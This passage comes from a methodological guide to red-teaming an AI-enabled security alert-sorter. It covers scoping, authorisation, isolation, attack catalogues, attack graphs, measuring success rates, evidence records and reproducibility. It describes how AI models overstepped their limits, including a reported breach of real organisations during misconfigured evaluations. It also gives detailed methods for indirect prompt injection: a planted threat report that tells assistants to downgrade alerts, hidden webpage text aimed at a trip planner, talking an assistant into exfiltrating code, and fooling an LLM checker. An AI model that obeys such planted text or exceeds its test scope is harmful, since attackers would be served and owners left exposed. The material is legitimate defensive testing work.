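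*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also argues that real attackers can't see the gradients of a network intrusion detector, and that simple, blind changes to traffic are more practical. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real incidents, so it shows that their view has lasted but adds little evidence for it.

### Adversaries who plant text

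Indirect prompt injection needs no gradients, and people are already trying it. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies had mostly hidden the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which free tools made easy to add. Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor, so a threat model that considers only criminals would have missed them all.

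Google searched for prompt injections in an archive of the public web that adds two to three billion pages a month. Most of those it found were pranks, attempts at promotion, or instructions meant to guide or repel AI readers. A few tried to steal data or delete files, without much skill. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, and the archive leaves out most social media. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found live examples in the same period.

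These searches count attempts, which may fail. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and Google thought the file-deleting commands it found were unlikely to work. The searches are still good evidence that the technique is easy enough for pranksters and marketing departments to try. For most language-model systems, the remote author of content is therefore the first adversary to test against.

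Some scopes should still include gradient attacks. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers of openly released models have to defend against adversaries with full access to them. If the alert-sorter uses such a model, an intruder can download the same file and calculate gradients on their own hardware. Sinha and colleagues would choose between adversaries by weighing both the harm each could do and the likelihood of an attack, using current intelligence about real attackers. They also allow speculative threats, especially in research, if the testers state their assumptions and keep to them.

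### Whose permission the testers need

An owner can authorise attacks only on what it controls. If a shop runs its chatbot's model on its own servers, its permission may be enough, subject to the model's licence. If the shop instead sends each request to a model on an outside provider's servers, as many companies do, it can still authorise attacks on its own refund software. But a message meant to subvert the model also reaches the provider's machines, under terms the shop accepted when it opened the account. The provider has to allow such messages too, either in its general terms or in writing for this test.

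Testers can't take that permission for granted. Sinha and colleagues reported in 2025 that the usage policies of leading providers often did not protect good-faith security research. Providers revise their terms, so testers need to read the version in force at the time of the test and keep a copy with the rules of engagement. They should look for any ban on bypassing safeguards and for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take action against researchers who follow its published rules.

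A safe harbour or bug bounty binds only the company that offers it. Google runs a reward programme for outside researchers who find flaws in its AI, but permission to attack Google's products wouldn't license anyone to attack a shop that uses one. Even if the shop consents, the provider's abuse monitoring may suspend the account used for the test. If the live chatbot shares that account, customers will lose access to the chatbot too, so the testers should have their own account.

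If the provider refuses, the testers can still use OWASP's method of sending crafted requests to the surrounding software without going through the model. This can't show whether a customer could prompt the real model to make the same requests.

The agreement should also settle who will disclose weaknesses and to whom. A flaw in the model, unlike one in the shop's refund software, may concern everyone who uses the model, and possibly other providers. Sinha and colleagues mention that researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the client and the testers decide beforehand who will handle disclosure, and that the client allow publication after a grace period.

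Testers should take the same care with outsiders' property. To imitate a remote author of content, they should write their own web page and send email from their own account. Planting instructions in the comments on a stranger's blog would expose every AI system that reads those comments to the attack.

### Harm that outlasts the test or escapes it

A conventional test account is usually gone once the tester deletes it, but an assistant with memory can keep a tester's input and act on it later. The businesses in Microsoft's study relied on this. If a tester gets the live alert-sorter to store a note that a certain domain is harmless, it may keep dismissing alerts about that domain for months. Testers should therefore use separate accounts, copy the memory before they start, restore it afterwards and check that the planted entry is gone. They also need to find any tickets or summaries the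 assistant wrote in the meantime, because clearing its memory won't correct them.

Test data can also end up in training. The imaginary alert-sorter collects analysts' corrections every month, so a fake alert with a false "harmless" label could teach the next version to ignore real ones. Deleting the record after training would be too late. The owner should mark every test record and either keep those records out of training or stop collecting feedback until the test ends. If the owner uses an outside provider, the owner must also find out whether it keeps requests or trains on them.

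Tool calls can cause immediate harm, including to people who never agreed to the test. A refund moves real money, a message may reach a customer, and looking up a suspicious domain may reveal to an outside company what the analysts are investigating. Testers can replace the last step of each tool with a recorder that logs the payment or message without sending it. But they should leave the permission checks in place, because a replacement that approved every call would make a behavioural susceptibility look like a confirmed penetration.

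Agents need tighter rules of engagement because they choose their own steps, and nobody can approve every step in advance. This applies whether the agent is the target or a tool the testers use. The rules should list the addresses the agent may contact, cap its actions and spending, restrict it to credentials that work only in the test, and name a person who will watch it and can stop it. Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because the model might not follow an instruction to stay within scope.

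The isolation can also be faulty. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. None was an intended target. A diagram showing an isolated test network is therefore poor evidence that the isolation works.

Before starting the agent, testers can check whether anything in the test environment can reach the public internet. From inside the environment, they should try to contact a server of their own by every route the agent might use, including web proxies, name lookups and package servers. If any attempt reaches the server, the test should wait until somebody has closed that route. Testers should repeat the check whenever anyone changes the configuration, since adding one tool may open a new route.

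## Finding weaknesses and joining them into attack paths

Once the scope is agreed and an isolated environment is ready, the testers can begin discovery. In a conventional test, much of this work is matching the version numbers that services report against public lists of known flaws. The best-known list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw an identifier so that scanners, vendors and testers can all refer to it the same way.

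Matching works because copies of a program are identical. If a researcher shows that one version of a web server lets strangers run commands, every unpatched copy of that version probably has the same flaw, and nobody needs to rediscover it.

Testers can still check most of the alert-sorter in the conventional way, by reading its libraries' version numbers and the settings of its interfaces and cloud accounts. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider conventional testing the right method for ordinary weaknesses in AI-enabled systems, such as an exposed interface to the model, a service account with too many permissions, or a vulnerable plugin. An excessive permission has no CVE entry, but a tester can find it in the account's settings regardless of how the model behaves.

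Whether the assistant obeys a planted instruction depends on the model, the developer's standing instructions, and the documents the software retrieved that day. Two companies using the same dated version of the same model could get opposite results from the same attack, so nobody can look up the answer.

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (*ATAG*, 2025) found no equivalent of CVE for language models, so they started one. Each record links a named attack to a model version and notes which tools the model could use. It also includes the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attack worked) if the original source measured it. The rate is 64% for one attack that extracts sensitive information from a small Llama 3 model.

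The database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. With little more than one record per version, a tester can learn almost nothing from a missing attack. A match doesn't prove much either, because somebody else measured that 64% with different instructions and documents, but it is a reasonable guide to what to try first.

### Catalogues of attacks

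When testers can't look up a flaw, they can still look up ways to attack AI-enabled systems in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how conventional intruders behave. Both catalogues group techniques under tactics. A tactic is an adversary's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting in or taking data out, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Arpashree writes in *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI*, a post for the security vendor Akto, that ATLAS has two tactics with no real counterpart in ATT&CK: gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

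The number of techniques in the catalogue rose by about half in eleven months. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By November, version 5.1.0 had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, the figures that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, last updated in August 2026, lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. A client who reads "tested against ATLAS" should ask which release the testers used.

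Many of the additions concern agents. One covers a tool that works as described until a company approves it, and that its publisher then changes to do harm. A team that reviews each tool only once would miss the change. Another addition covers text planted in an agent's memory, where it can affect later sessions.

The obvious way into the alert-sorter is prompt injection, which ATLAS divides into direct, indirect and triggered forms. *SoK* (2026), a study of how attackers construct prompt injections, treats all three as delivery channels, which describe how the text reaches the model rather than how the attacker words it. ATLAS therefore helps a tester decide where to plant text more than what to write.

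The evidence behind the entries varies too. Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has given techniques a maturity level of "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". "Feasible" means only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so Arpashree's claim that every technique traces back to something that actually happened is too generous if it means a real attack. A tester with two weeks could sensibly start with the more mature entries, although attackers may be using the others without anyone having noticed.

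ATLAS also has gaps. When Arpashree wrote, it had no technique named for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so testers had to file such attacks under broader headings. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an October release of ATT&CK that adds its own AI-focused techniques, which a tester who consults only ATLAS may miss. Many real attacks will need entries from both catalogues.

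A catalogue also doesn't help with components that nobody knows about. Arpashree advises companies to list all their agents and tool connections before testing against ATLAS. The advice is sound, although Akto sells software that makes such lists.

OWASP's AI Testing Guide, first released in November 2025, groups tests by the part of the system they examine: application, model, infrastructure or data. This is useful for teams that test only the chat window. But no team will run every test in either catalogue, and a report that lists only what the testers tried can make the testing look complete when it wasn't.

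OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate collection of guidance, therefore tells testers to set a minimum level of coverage in advance and to report every category of threat they left out. This advice is good and takes almost no effort to follow, but the AI Exchange counts the gaps as findings. They aren't findings in the usual sense, because nobody has evidence of a weakness, and a client who sees "memory poisoning: not tested" at the bottom of a severity table may take it for a minor problem. It would be clearer to list the gaps separately.

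### One test from objective to remedy

The imaginary alert-sorter is a good case for trying OWASP's nine-step procedure for testing prompt injection. The objective, which the system's owner chose earlier, is that the assistant must not downgrade a high-rated alert until an analyst approves. The adversary is an outsider with a website and no login.

This outsider has an advantage because they choose the domain their malware will contact, and that domain will appear in the alert. When the assistant searches outside threat reports for the domain, it may find a page that the outsider wrote. The page looks like a report but includes text telling AI assistants to rate alerts about this domain as low. If the assistant treats that text as an instruction, it may downgrade a real intrusion.

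The testers begin by collecting known injection attacks and checking that these cover the main strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions or hiding text in an encoding. They set aside any attack whose success the owner could tolerate, which probably includes getting the alert-sorter to write a limerick.

Next they tailor the attacks to the system. This step is important because the collected attacks are ones that somebody has already seen. In NVISO's anecdote, a variation on a known attack defeated the chatbot. For the alert-sorter, they would write attacks that discuss alerts, domains and severity in the style of a threat report.

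The testers then need a way to detect whether each attack succeeded. OWASP says that when an attack targets an action, checking for the effect downstream usually works better than scanning the model's output. The assistant might write that it is escalating an incident but set the severity to low, and the severity determines who gets woken up. The testers therefore check the severity field in the ticket log.

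Testers also have to send the attack through the real system, including its filters. For an indirect injection, this means publishing a page on their own website and letting the retrieval software find it. Pasting the text into the model's input would be quicker, but it would skip retrieval, the step an outsider controls least.

OWASP recommends confirming that the planted document is retrieved before testing whether the model acts on it. Otherwise, a failed attack could mean either that the assistant read the document and ignored the instruction, or that it never saw the document. In the second case, an attacker could still succeed by placing a document where it will be retrieved. OWASP also suggests placing some documents where they seem unlikely to rank highly, because the software that reorders search results can bring up unexpected passages.

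The testers first run the same alerts without the planted page. If the assistant sometimes downgrades them anyway, the testers have to compare the later runs with that baseline, or they will attribute ordinary mistakes to the attack.

Testers then vary the wording and formatting, and repeat each attack several times with the model version, prompt, tools and permissions that the live system uses. OWASP gives little weight to a system's resistance if it stops most variations but not all. Tools for generating variations are easy to get, so partial resistance mainly stops casual attackers.

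Under OWASP's rule, a system that is successfully injected fails the test only if its owner can't accept the harm, given how likely an attacker is to get the text in. If the attack raises an alarm and somebody would respond in time, the owner may reasonably accept the risk. That argument is weak for the alert-sorter, since the attack works by suppressing the alarm. The intruder also owns the website, so nobody would notice that the page has changed.

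If the owner decides that the system has failed, one possible remedy is to remove the assistant's permission to lower the severity of high-rated alerts, so that only an analyst can do it. The testers then rerun the test with the original page and some new variants. OWASP recommends repeating the test regularly, at least before each deployment.

### Conditions, actions and goals

The planted page is one route to one bad outcome, and any sizeable system has many. Testers can map these routes in an attack graph, which consists of conditions, actions and goals. A condition is a fact about the system or the adversary, such as "the internet can reach the web server". An action becomes possible when all of its conditions hold. It creates a new condition, such as "the adversary controls the web server", which may make further actions possible. A goal is a condition that the adversary ultimately wants,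 and an attack path is a route through the graph that ends at a goal.

Such a graph shows which repairs would help most. Suppose the alert-sorter reads both web pages and ticket comments. An adversary can plant text in either, so closing one leaves the other open. But planted text can downgrade an alert only if the alert-sorter reads it, obeys it and has permission to change the severity. Removing that permission breaks every path of this kind, including any the testers haven't thought of.

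MulVAL is an open-source program that builds these graphs from a list of facts and a set of rules. It can take known flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database and network details from a scanner such as Nessus. In its original form, it therefore misses the same flaws as version matching.

MulVAL could show that an attacker was able to change a file on a server, but it could not represent that the file was training data or that changing it would alter the decisions of a model running elsewhere. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They added rules for models, training data and the operations that connect them, and for attacks on learned components.

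Despite the paper's title, the demonstration uses a simplified, deliberately vulnerable environment. A public web server and a prediction service face the internet. The training server, a store of finished models and a feature store (a database of prepared training data) are behind a second firewall. The training server trains a new model every hour on whatever the feature store contains. The adversary aims to make the model misclassify an input.

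MulVAL found two main paths to that goal. The shorter one has three phases and uses no conventional flaw:

1. The attacker connects to the prediction service, which is open to the internet.
2. Posing as a legitimate client, the attacker gets permission to send it queries.
3. The attacker keeps adjusting an input, guided only by the service's decisions, until the model gets it wrong.

The longer one has five phases and combines conventional flaws with poisoning:

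1. The attacker connects to the public web server.
2. A flaw in its Apache software lets the attacker take control of it.
3. From there the attacker reaches the feature store, because the inner firewall trusts the web server.
4. An SQL injection lets the attacker change the training data.
5. The attacker inserts poisoned examples, and the next hourly training run produces a model that misclassifies the chosen input.

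The five-phase path is the better argument for drawing a graph. A conventional tester might report the Apache flaw and the SQL injection, and a machine-learning specialist might report that the model is vulnerable to poisoning. On its own, the poisoning finding would look rather academic because an outsider has no access to the training data, but the two conventional flaws provide that access.

Bitton and colleagues then score each path by multiplying the likelihood of every exploit on it by the impact at the end:

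- Three phases: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20
- Five phases: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

They conclude that the owner should deal with the shorter path first, even though poisoning does more damage, because the longer path requires more of the attacker's steps to succeed.

The numbers give only weak support for that advice, though it may still be good. The likelihoods of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 come from a conventional scoring system, which uses them to rate how complicated an attack is, and nobody measured them on this model. The paper's printed formula also gives the highest likelihood to the attacks that perform worst, while its worked example does the reverse. The example is almost certainly what the researchers intended, but with the printed formula the five-phase path scores 0.203 and the three-phase path 0.201, which changes their order.

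The list of paths is more useful than their ranking, but it is incomplete. The researchers limited the search to one goal and two attack techniques to keep the diagram readable.

### Paths through agents

An influence path is an attack path, or part of one, that works by steering a learned component. In Bitton's environment, it covers the last one or two phases of the attack. With agents, it can cover almost the whole attack, because each agent's output becomes the next agent's input.

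Gandhi and colleagues extended MulVAL to cover this case and tried it on two applications, a trip planner and an automatic email responder. The trip planner runs three agents in sequence: the first extracts the destination and dates from a user's request, the second researches the destination on the web, and the third writes an itinerary. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

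In the attack, a tourist asks for a cultural trip to Palermo, and the attacker adds a line to the request telling the planner to favour a particular travel blog. The first agent passes this instruction on. The second visits the blog, where text invisible to human readers praises a "restaurant" at a location the attacker has chosen. The third puts it in the itinerary, and the tourist goes there. In the graph, each agent's failure is a precondition for the next agent's failure.

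The case study shows that a graph can represent an attack like this. It is weaker evidence that a graph can reveal one, because the researchers wrote the rules with this scenario in mind. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) defines attack-path modelling as representing all feasible progressions from the first compromise to the final objective. A program like MulVAL falls short of that ideal because it can only find paths made of steps for which somebody has written a rule.

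A penetration tester would also worry that the rules count the first agent as vulnerable whenever it receives user input, runs on a susceptible model and lacks an input filter, whether or not the attacker has access to the request. In this scenario the request belongs to somebody else, so an outsider would need a way to alter it, perhaps through a link that fills in the request box. The threat model should include that step.

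The rule also treats the filter as either present or missing, so once a developer adds one, the condition fails and the path disappears from the graph. That would be right for a parameterised query, but a prompt injection filter usually stops only some attacks, so the path still exists with a lower chance of success.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has described an attack path through a client's internal assistant, which managed the client's source code and the automated systems for building and releasing its software (Help Net Security, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, 2026). The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, which was true. They then gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code and uploaded it there.

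The network didn't block the upload because GitHub was on the client's list of approved domains, presumably so that the company's own developers could work. But anyone can open a GitHub account, so approving the domain also allowed uploads to attackers' accounts. A graph would have made this easier to see by including the condition "the assistant can send data to a site where the adversary has an account".

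The programmer Simon Willison quickly checks for such cases by asking whether a system combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites it by that name. Mandiant's assistant had at least the private data and the way to communicate, and it took instructions it shouldn't have trusted. The alert-sorter has all three, if its domain lookups count as communication.

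The test is a good way to find places where data could leak. It is less good as a general account of what makes prompt injection dangerous, which is how *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* presents it. An intruder who wants an alert downgraded doesn't need any data to leave the company, so blocking all outgoing traffic from the alert-sorter wouldn't prevent the attack.

### How often the planted page works

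A graph can show that the planted page might work. The owner will also want to know how often it works, so the testers run the attack 50 times. Each run begins with a clean memory and a high-rated alert that mentions the intruder's domain. The counts below are invented.

| Step | What must already have happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves the planted page | The alert names the intruder's domain | 35 of 50 runs (70%) |
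| It obeys the page and downgrades the alert | It has retrieved the page | 14 of those 35 runs (40%) |
| The downgrade gets past a later check | It has wrongly downgraded the alert | 1 in 4 (25%) |

The first two steps give 35/50 × 14/35 = 14/50, or 28%. The later check is a second piece of software that reviews each downgrade. In a separate test it stopped three quarters of the wrong downgrades, which would leave a quarter of 28%, or 7%. The 7% is a projection that combines results from separate tests. The 28% is also an estimate, and with only 50 runs the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

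Dividing 14 by 50 gives the 28% without the step in between, but the separate rates are still useful because they lead to different repairs. If the assistant had retrieved the page in 15 runs and obeyed it in 14, the total would be the same, but the owner would know that the model obeyed the page in nearly every run that retrieved it, and that the attack usually failed only because the page wasn't retrieved.

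Each rate is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 40% covers only runs in which the assistant had the page. A tester who pasted the page straight into the model's input might also measure about 40%, but would overstate the risk by reporting it as the success rate of the whole attack.

A subtler mistake is to measure the steps on different alerts and multiply the results. Suppose that 25 of the 50 alerts involved a domain the company had never seen before, and 25 involved one already in its records. The assistant had little else to read about the new domains, so it retrieved the planted page in all 25 runs and obeyed it in 13. For the familiar domains, it retrieved the page in 10 runs and obeyed it in one. The totals are still 35 retrievals and 14 successful attacks, but the attack succeeded in 52% of the runs with new domains and 4% of the runs with familiar ones. The overall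 rate of 28% is therefore a poor estimate for either group.

An intruder can choose which group to be in, because a new domain costs a few pounds. This is the main reason to be careful when calculating the likelihood of an attack path. Bitton's graph attaches a fixed likelihood to each flaw, but the rates for a learned component depend partly on what the adversary does, and the adversary will try to raise them.

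The check can fail in the same way. If the owner measured its 75% on the assistant's ordinary mistakes, it may not hold for mistakes an intruder has arranged. Suppose the check is a second language model that reads the assistant's explanation and decides whether it is convincing. The planted page can supply a convincing explanation along with the instruction. If the check then stopped only a quarter of the wrong downgrades, an intruder with a new domain would succeed in 52% × 3/4 = 39% of attempts, rather than the 7% the owner expected, without altering the model, its permissions or the check.

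A check based on fixed detection rules wouldn't take the explanation as input, so it would be harder to mislead that way. Its errors would be less correlated with the assistant's, so the 75% figure would be more likely to hold.

An outsider can't see the ticket log, which can make it hard to adapt the attack. But if the assistant fetches pages directly, the intruder's own web server records each visit, so the intruder can keep improving the retrieval step. It is harder to tell whether the assistant followed the intruder's instructions, and the clearest sign would be that nobody responded to the intrusion.

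Testers therefore also need time to adapt their attack before they measure its success rate. They might spend several days rewriting the page and trying different domains, then settle on one version for the 50 runs. They should report how long they spent on this and what they could see that an intruder couldn't, because a success rate is more worrying if it took an hour to reach than if it took a week with access to the ticket log.

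## The evidence chain

An owner can verify that the planted page worked in 14 of 50 runs only if the testers kept a record of each run. Conventional testers already keep such records. NIST recommends that they log the date and time of every action, who took it, the source and target machines, the tool and the exact command. If a server crashes or a real intruder appears during the test, the owner can also use the log to check whether the testers were responsible.

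Testers need to record evidence that an attack worked, as well as the commands they ran. In the SQL injection, the proof was the saved request and response. When an attack changes something, testers also record the state of the system before and after, for instance to show that a new administrator's account now exists. The report then gives the steps in order, so a developer who doubts it can log in, type the same text and see the same page. These steps are the most convincing part of the report because the developer can check the result without trusting the testers' records.

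It works less well for the alert-sorter. The attack failed in 36 of 50 runs, so a developer who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong and may dismiss the finding as a false alarm. Proving the flaw exists therefore depends much more on what the testers saved.

### One run, link by link

An evidence chain is the set of records that link the adversary's action to the system's behaviour and to the harm. The table traces run 17, one of the 14 successful runs. The run and all the counts in this example are invented.

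| What happened | Record that proves it | Doubt if the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider published a false threat report | A dated copy of the page | The page may have contained different text that day |
| The assistant's software fetched the page | The web server's log and the retrieval log | The testers may have pasted the text in themselves |
| The model received the planted text | The complete input sent to the model | The model may have made an ordinary mistake |
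| The model asked to set the severity to low | The raw output, including the tool call | Another program or person may have made the change |
| The ticket software made the change | The ticket's history, with the account responsible | The software may have refused the request |
| The objective failed | The original high rating, and an approval log with no entry for this alert | An analyst may have approved the downgrade |

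Proof that the software fetched a page doesn't establish that the model read all of it. Retrieval software often splits a page into passages and passes on only those that seem relevant. If it dropped the planted sentences, the model made its mistake for some other reason. Testers should therefore save the full input immediately before it goes to the model, including the standing instructions and every retrieved passage. If an outside provider hosts the model, it may add instructions or filters after that point, which the client can't log.

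The records also come from several machines, whose clocks may differ by a few seconds, and a busy company can process several alerts in that time. The simplest solution is to give each run a number and include it in every log. The outsider's web server won't record that number, so the testers have to match its entries by time and should synchronise the clocks before they start.

When a person is part of the workflow, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the report to document how the system's output shaped that person's judgement. Suppose an analyst had approved the downgrade after reading a misleading summary. The testers would need the summary as it appeared on the analyst's screen and any other evidence shown there. They could also ask why the analyst approved it, though people aren't always right about their own reasons.

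In run 17, the chain ends at the severity field because the testers measured the later check on downgrades separately. A downgrade without approval is enough to violate the objective as the owner worded it, but the report shouldn't present it as evidence that the intrusion would have gone unnoticed.

### The minimum record

For the finding as a whole, Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a minimum record with nine elements. For the alert-sorter it might look like this:

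| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider with a website and no login, who can't read the standing instructions or change the model |
| Operational objective | The assistant must not downgrade a high-rated alert until an analyst approves |
| Influence surface | Outside web pages that the assistant retrieves when it looks up a domain |
| Adversarial scenario | The outsider publishes a false threat report containing instructions to AI assistants, then uses the domain in an intrusion |
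| Induced behaviour | The assistant asks the ticket software to change the severity from high to low |
| Objective violation | The severity changes without an analyst's approval |
| Reproducibility evidence | 14 of 50 runs with the planted text and 0 of 50 without it; one dated model version; prompt version 12; saved copies of every input |
| Operational impact | Analysts may respond late, or not at all, if the later check also misses the downgrade |
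| Remediation guidance | Remove the assistant's permission to lower high ratings |

This is a good checklist, but only part of it is evidence. The owner and the testers agreed on the threat model and the objective before the test, and the entries on impact and remediation are the testers' opinions. An owner could accept all the testers' observations and still disagree about what to do, so the report should separate observations from opinions.

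The nine elements also leave out the baseline run. The paper has one in its worked example, so this is probably an oversight.

### The control run

A control run can be stricter than a baseline that omits the planted page. Here the testers leave the false threat report on the web but delete the sentences addressed to AI assistants. When they rerun the same 50 alerts, the assistant downgrades none of them.

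Ordinary error is a poor explanation for the 14 failures. The testers ran each alert once with the planted text and once without it, and 14 alerts produced a failure only when the text was present. If the text made no difference, each of those failures would have been equally likely to occur in either run, and the chance of all 14 occurring with the text would be 1 in 2¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,000.

The assistant may sometimes make the mistake by itself, even though it didn't in the 50 control runs. If its true error rate were 2%, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs. But an error rate that low couldn't plausibly produce the 14 failures in the other 50 runs.

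Individual transcripts are also more useful because no control run failed. If five had failed, the testers could still have shown that the text made failure more likely. But some of the 14 failures would probably have happened without it, and nobody could tell whether run 17 was one of them.

Taking down the whole page would make a weaker control, because the page also describes the domain as harmless. The assistant might lower the severity because it accepts that description, without obeying any instruction. That would still be a weakness, but teaching the assistant to ignore instructions in web pages wouldn't fix it.

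The testers need to check that the edited page reaches the model about as often as the original did. If the software retrieved it in 3 control runs instead of roughly 35, the absence of failures would mean very little. They should also alternate between attack and control runs. If they did all the controls on Monday and all the attacks on Thursday, a change to the model on Wednesday could explain the difference.

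### Why an exact repeat may fail

Even with complete records, the testers may not be able to reproduce run 17 word for word. The best-known reason is sampling, the partly random choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word). A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and some systems also let the user fix the seed, the number that determines the random sequence. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input should give the same output.

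Even at temperature zero, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer, but then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

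This happens because computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests as a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text may change with it.

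Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences can affect a model's results. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. Across these set-ups, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a mathematics test, but about 1 point on a larger test. The variation on the first test disappeared when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format. Reasoning models were affected more, probably because they write thousands of tokens before answering, so a small early difference can grow.

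The two groups disagree about why repeated runs give different outputs. Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, while Thinking Machines Lab argues that this plays no part when a model is answering requests and that batch size is responsible. The results from the 12 set-ups don't settle the matter, because the set-ups also differed in batch size. Under either explanation, a saved seed and a temperature of zero don't guarantee a tester an exact repeat.

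Numerical differences also matter at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they have a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack that works only sometimes may well depend on a few tokens in that middle range.

An owner who runs the model on its own servers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. SGLang, a program for running models, also offers this option, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mentions another scheme that enforces exact repetition only for the requests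 that need it. This would suit a penetration test because ordinary users wouldn't have to wait longer.

Repeating a run exactly helps a developer see what happened in it, but a thousand identical runs give no more information than one about how often the attack works. If the live system varies from run to run, most of the test runs should too.

The system under test can also change between runs. The retrieval index, the searchable collection of documents, changes whenever somebody adds to it, so a page that ranked third on Tuesday may rank ninth on Friday. The provider of a hosted model may also make unannounced changes. Even if the testers use a dated model version, the provider can alter the filters or software around it. To detect such changes, testers can run a fixed set of harmless alerts every morning and compare how often the assistant chooses each severity. A sudden shift would be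 a reason to stop combining old runs with new ones.

### What to freeze, log and hash

Testers should freeze whatever they control, which usually includes the model version, the standing instructions, the temperature, the tools' permissions and the contents of the assistant's memory. They should log the rest in every run. Allahbakhsh and colleagues' list of items to log includes the alert, the retrieved documents, the output, the tool calls, the recommended severity, the ticket's final state and the frozen settings. If the owner hosts the model, testers should also log the hardware and software versions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a different graphics processor, driver or library can change results even with a fixed seed.

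An owner can copy an internal document collection but not the whole web, so testers should save the retrieved passages in the order the model received them. A developer can then send the saved input to the model repeatedly. This replay skips retrieval, so it can't replace the full test. But if the attack later stops working, the replay helps show whether the planted text no longer reaches the model or the model no longer follows it.

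A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash. If the testers hash each run's records and send the client the hashes the same day, the client can later confirm that nobody has edited the files since. A hash can't show that the records were accurate in the first place, and it doesn't stop a tester from doing 200 runs and submitting only the 50 most impressive. Numbering the planned runs in advance and keeping the failures makes that kind of selection harder.

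The transcripts will probably contain personal data, because security alerts include employees' names, email addresses and sometimes parts of their messages. NIST advises testers to follow the legal department's rules on captured data, encrypt sensitive records, limit access to people who need it, and agree beforehand how long to keep the records. Testers can avoid much of the problem by using invented employees in the test alerts. OpenAI similarly requires outside researchers who report flaws in its products to use only their own test accounts as victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

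Where real data is unavoidable, the testers should remove it from a copy after the run, because removing it from the input would change what they are testing. They can give each name its own label, such as "Employee 4", and use it throughout so that a reader can still follow the events. Replacing an email address with its hash gives much less protection, because anyone with a staff list can hash every address on it and look for a match.

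Transcripts also contain the planted text, which still works. An AI assistant asked to summarize them for the report may follow the planted instructions too, and so could the alert-sorter if the finished report ends up in a collection it searches.

### What a transcript can't explain

The transcript shows what happened in run 17, and the control runs show that the planted text caused failures of this kind. Neither explains why the model followed the text in 14 of the runs that retrieved the page and ignored it in the other 21.

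Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In run 17, this text might mention that a threat report rates the domain as low risk and conclude that the severity should be low. Research on such reasoning gives testers grounds for caution about putting it at the top of the report, even though it looks like an explanation.

A common experiment adds a hint to a question, such as a claim that a professor favours a certain answer, and tests whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three models mentioned the hint in at least 93% of their reasoning texts but in no more than 5.3% of their final answers. A tester who could see only the answers would have missed nearly all of these mentions. The researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords, so the figures are rough. Two methods of judging whether the reasoning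 was faithful, meaning that it reflected what influenced the answer, also gave different overall rates, 69.7% and 82.6%.

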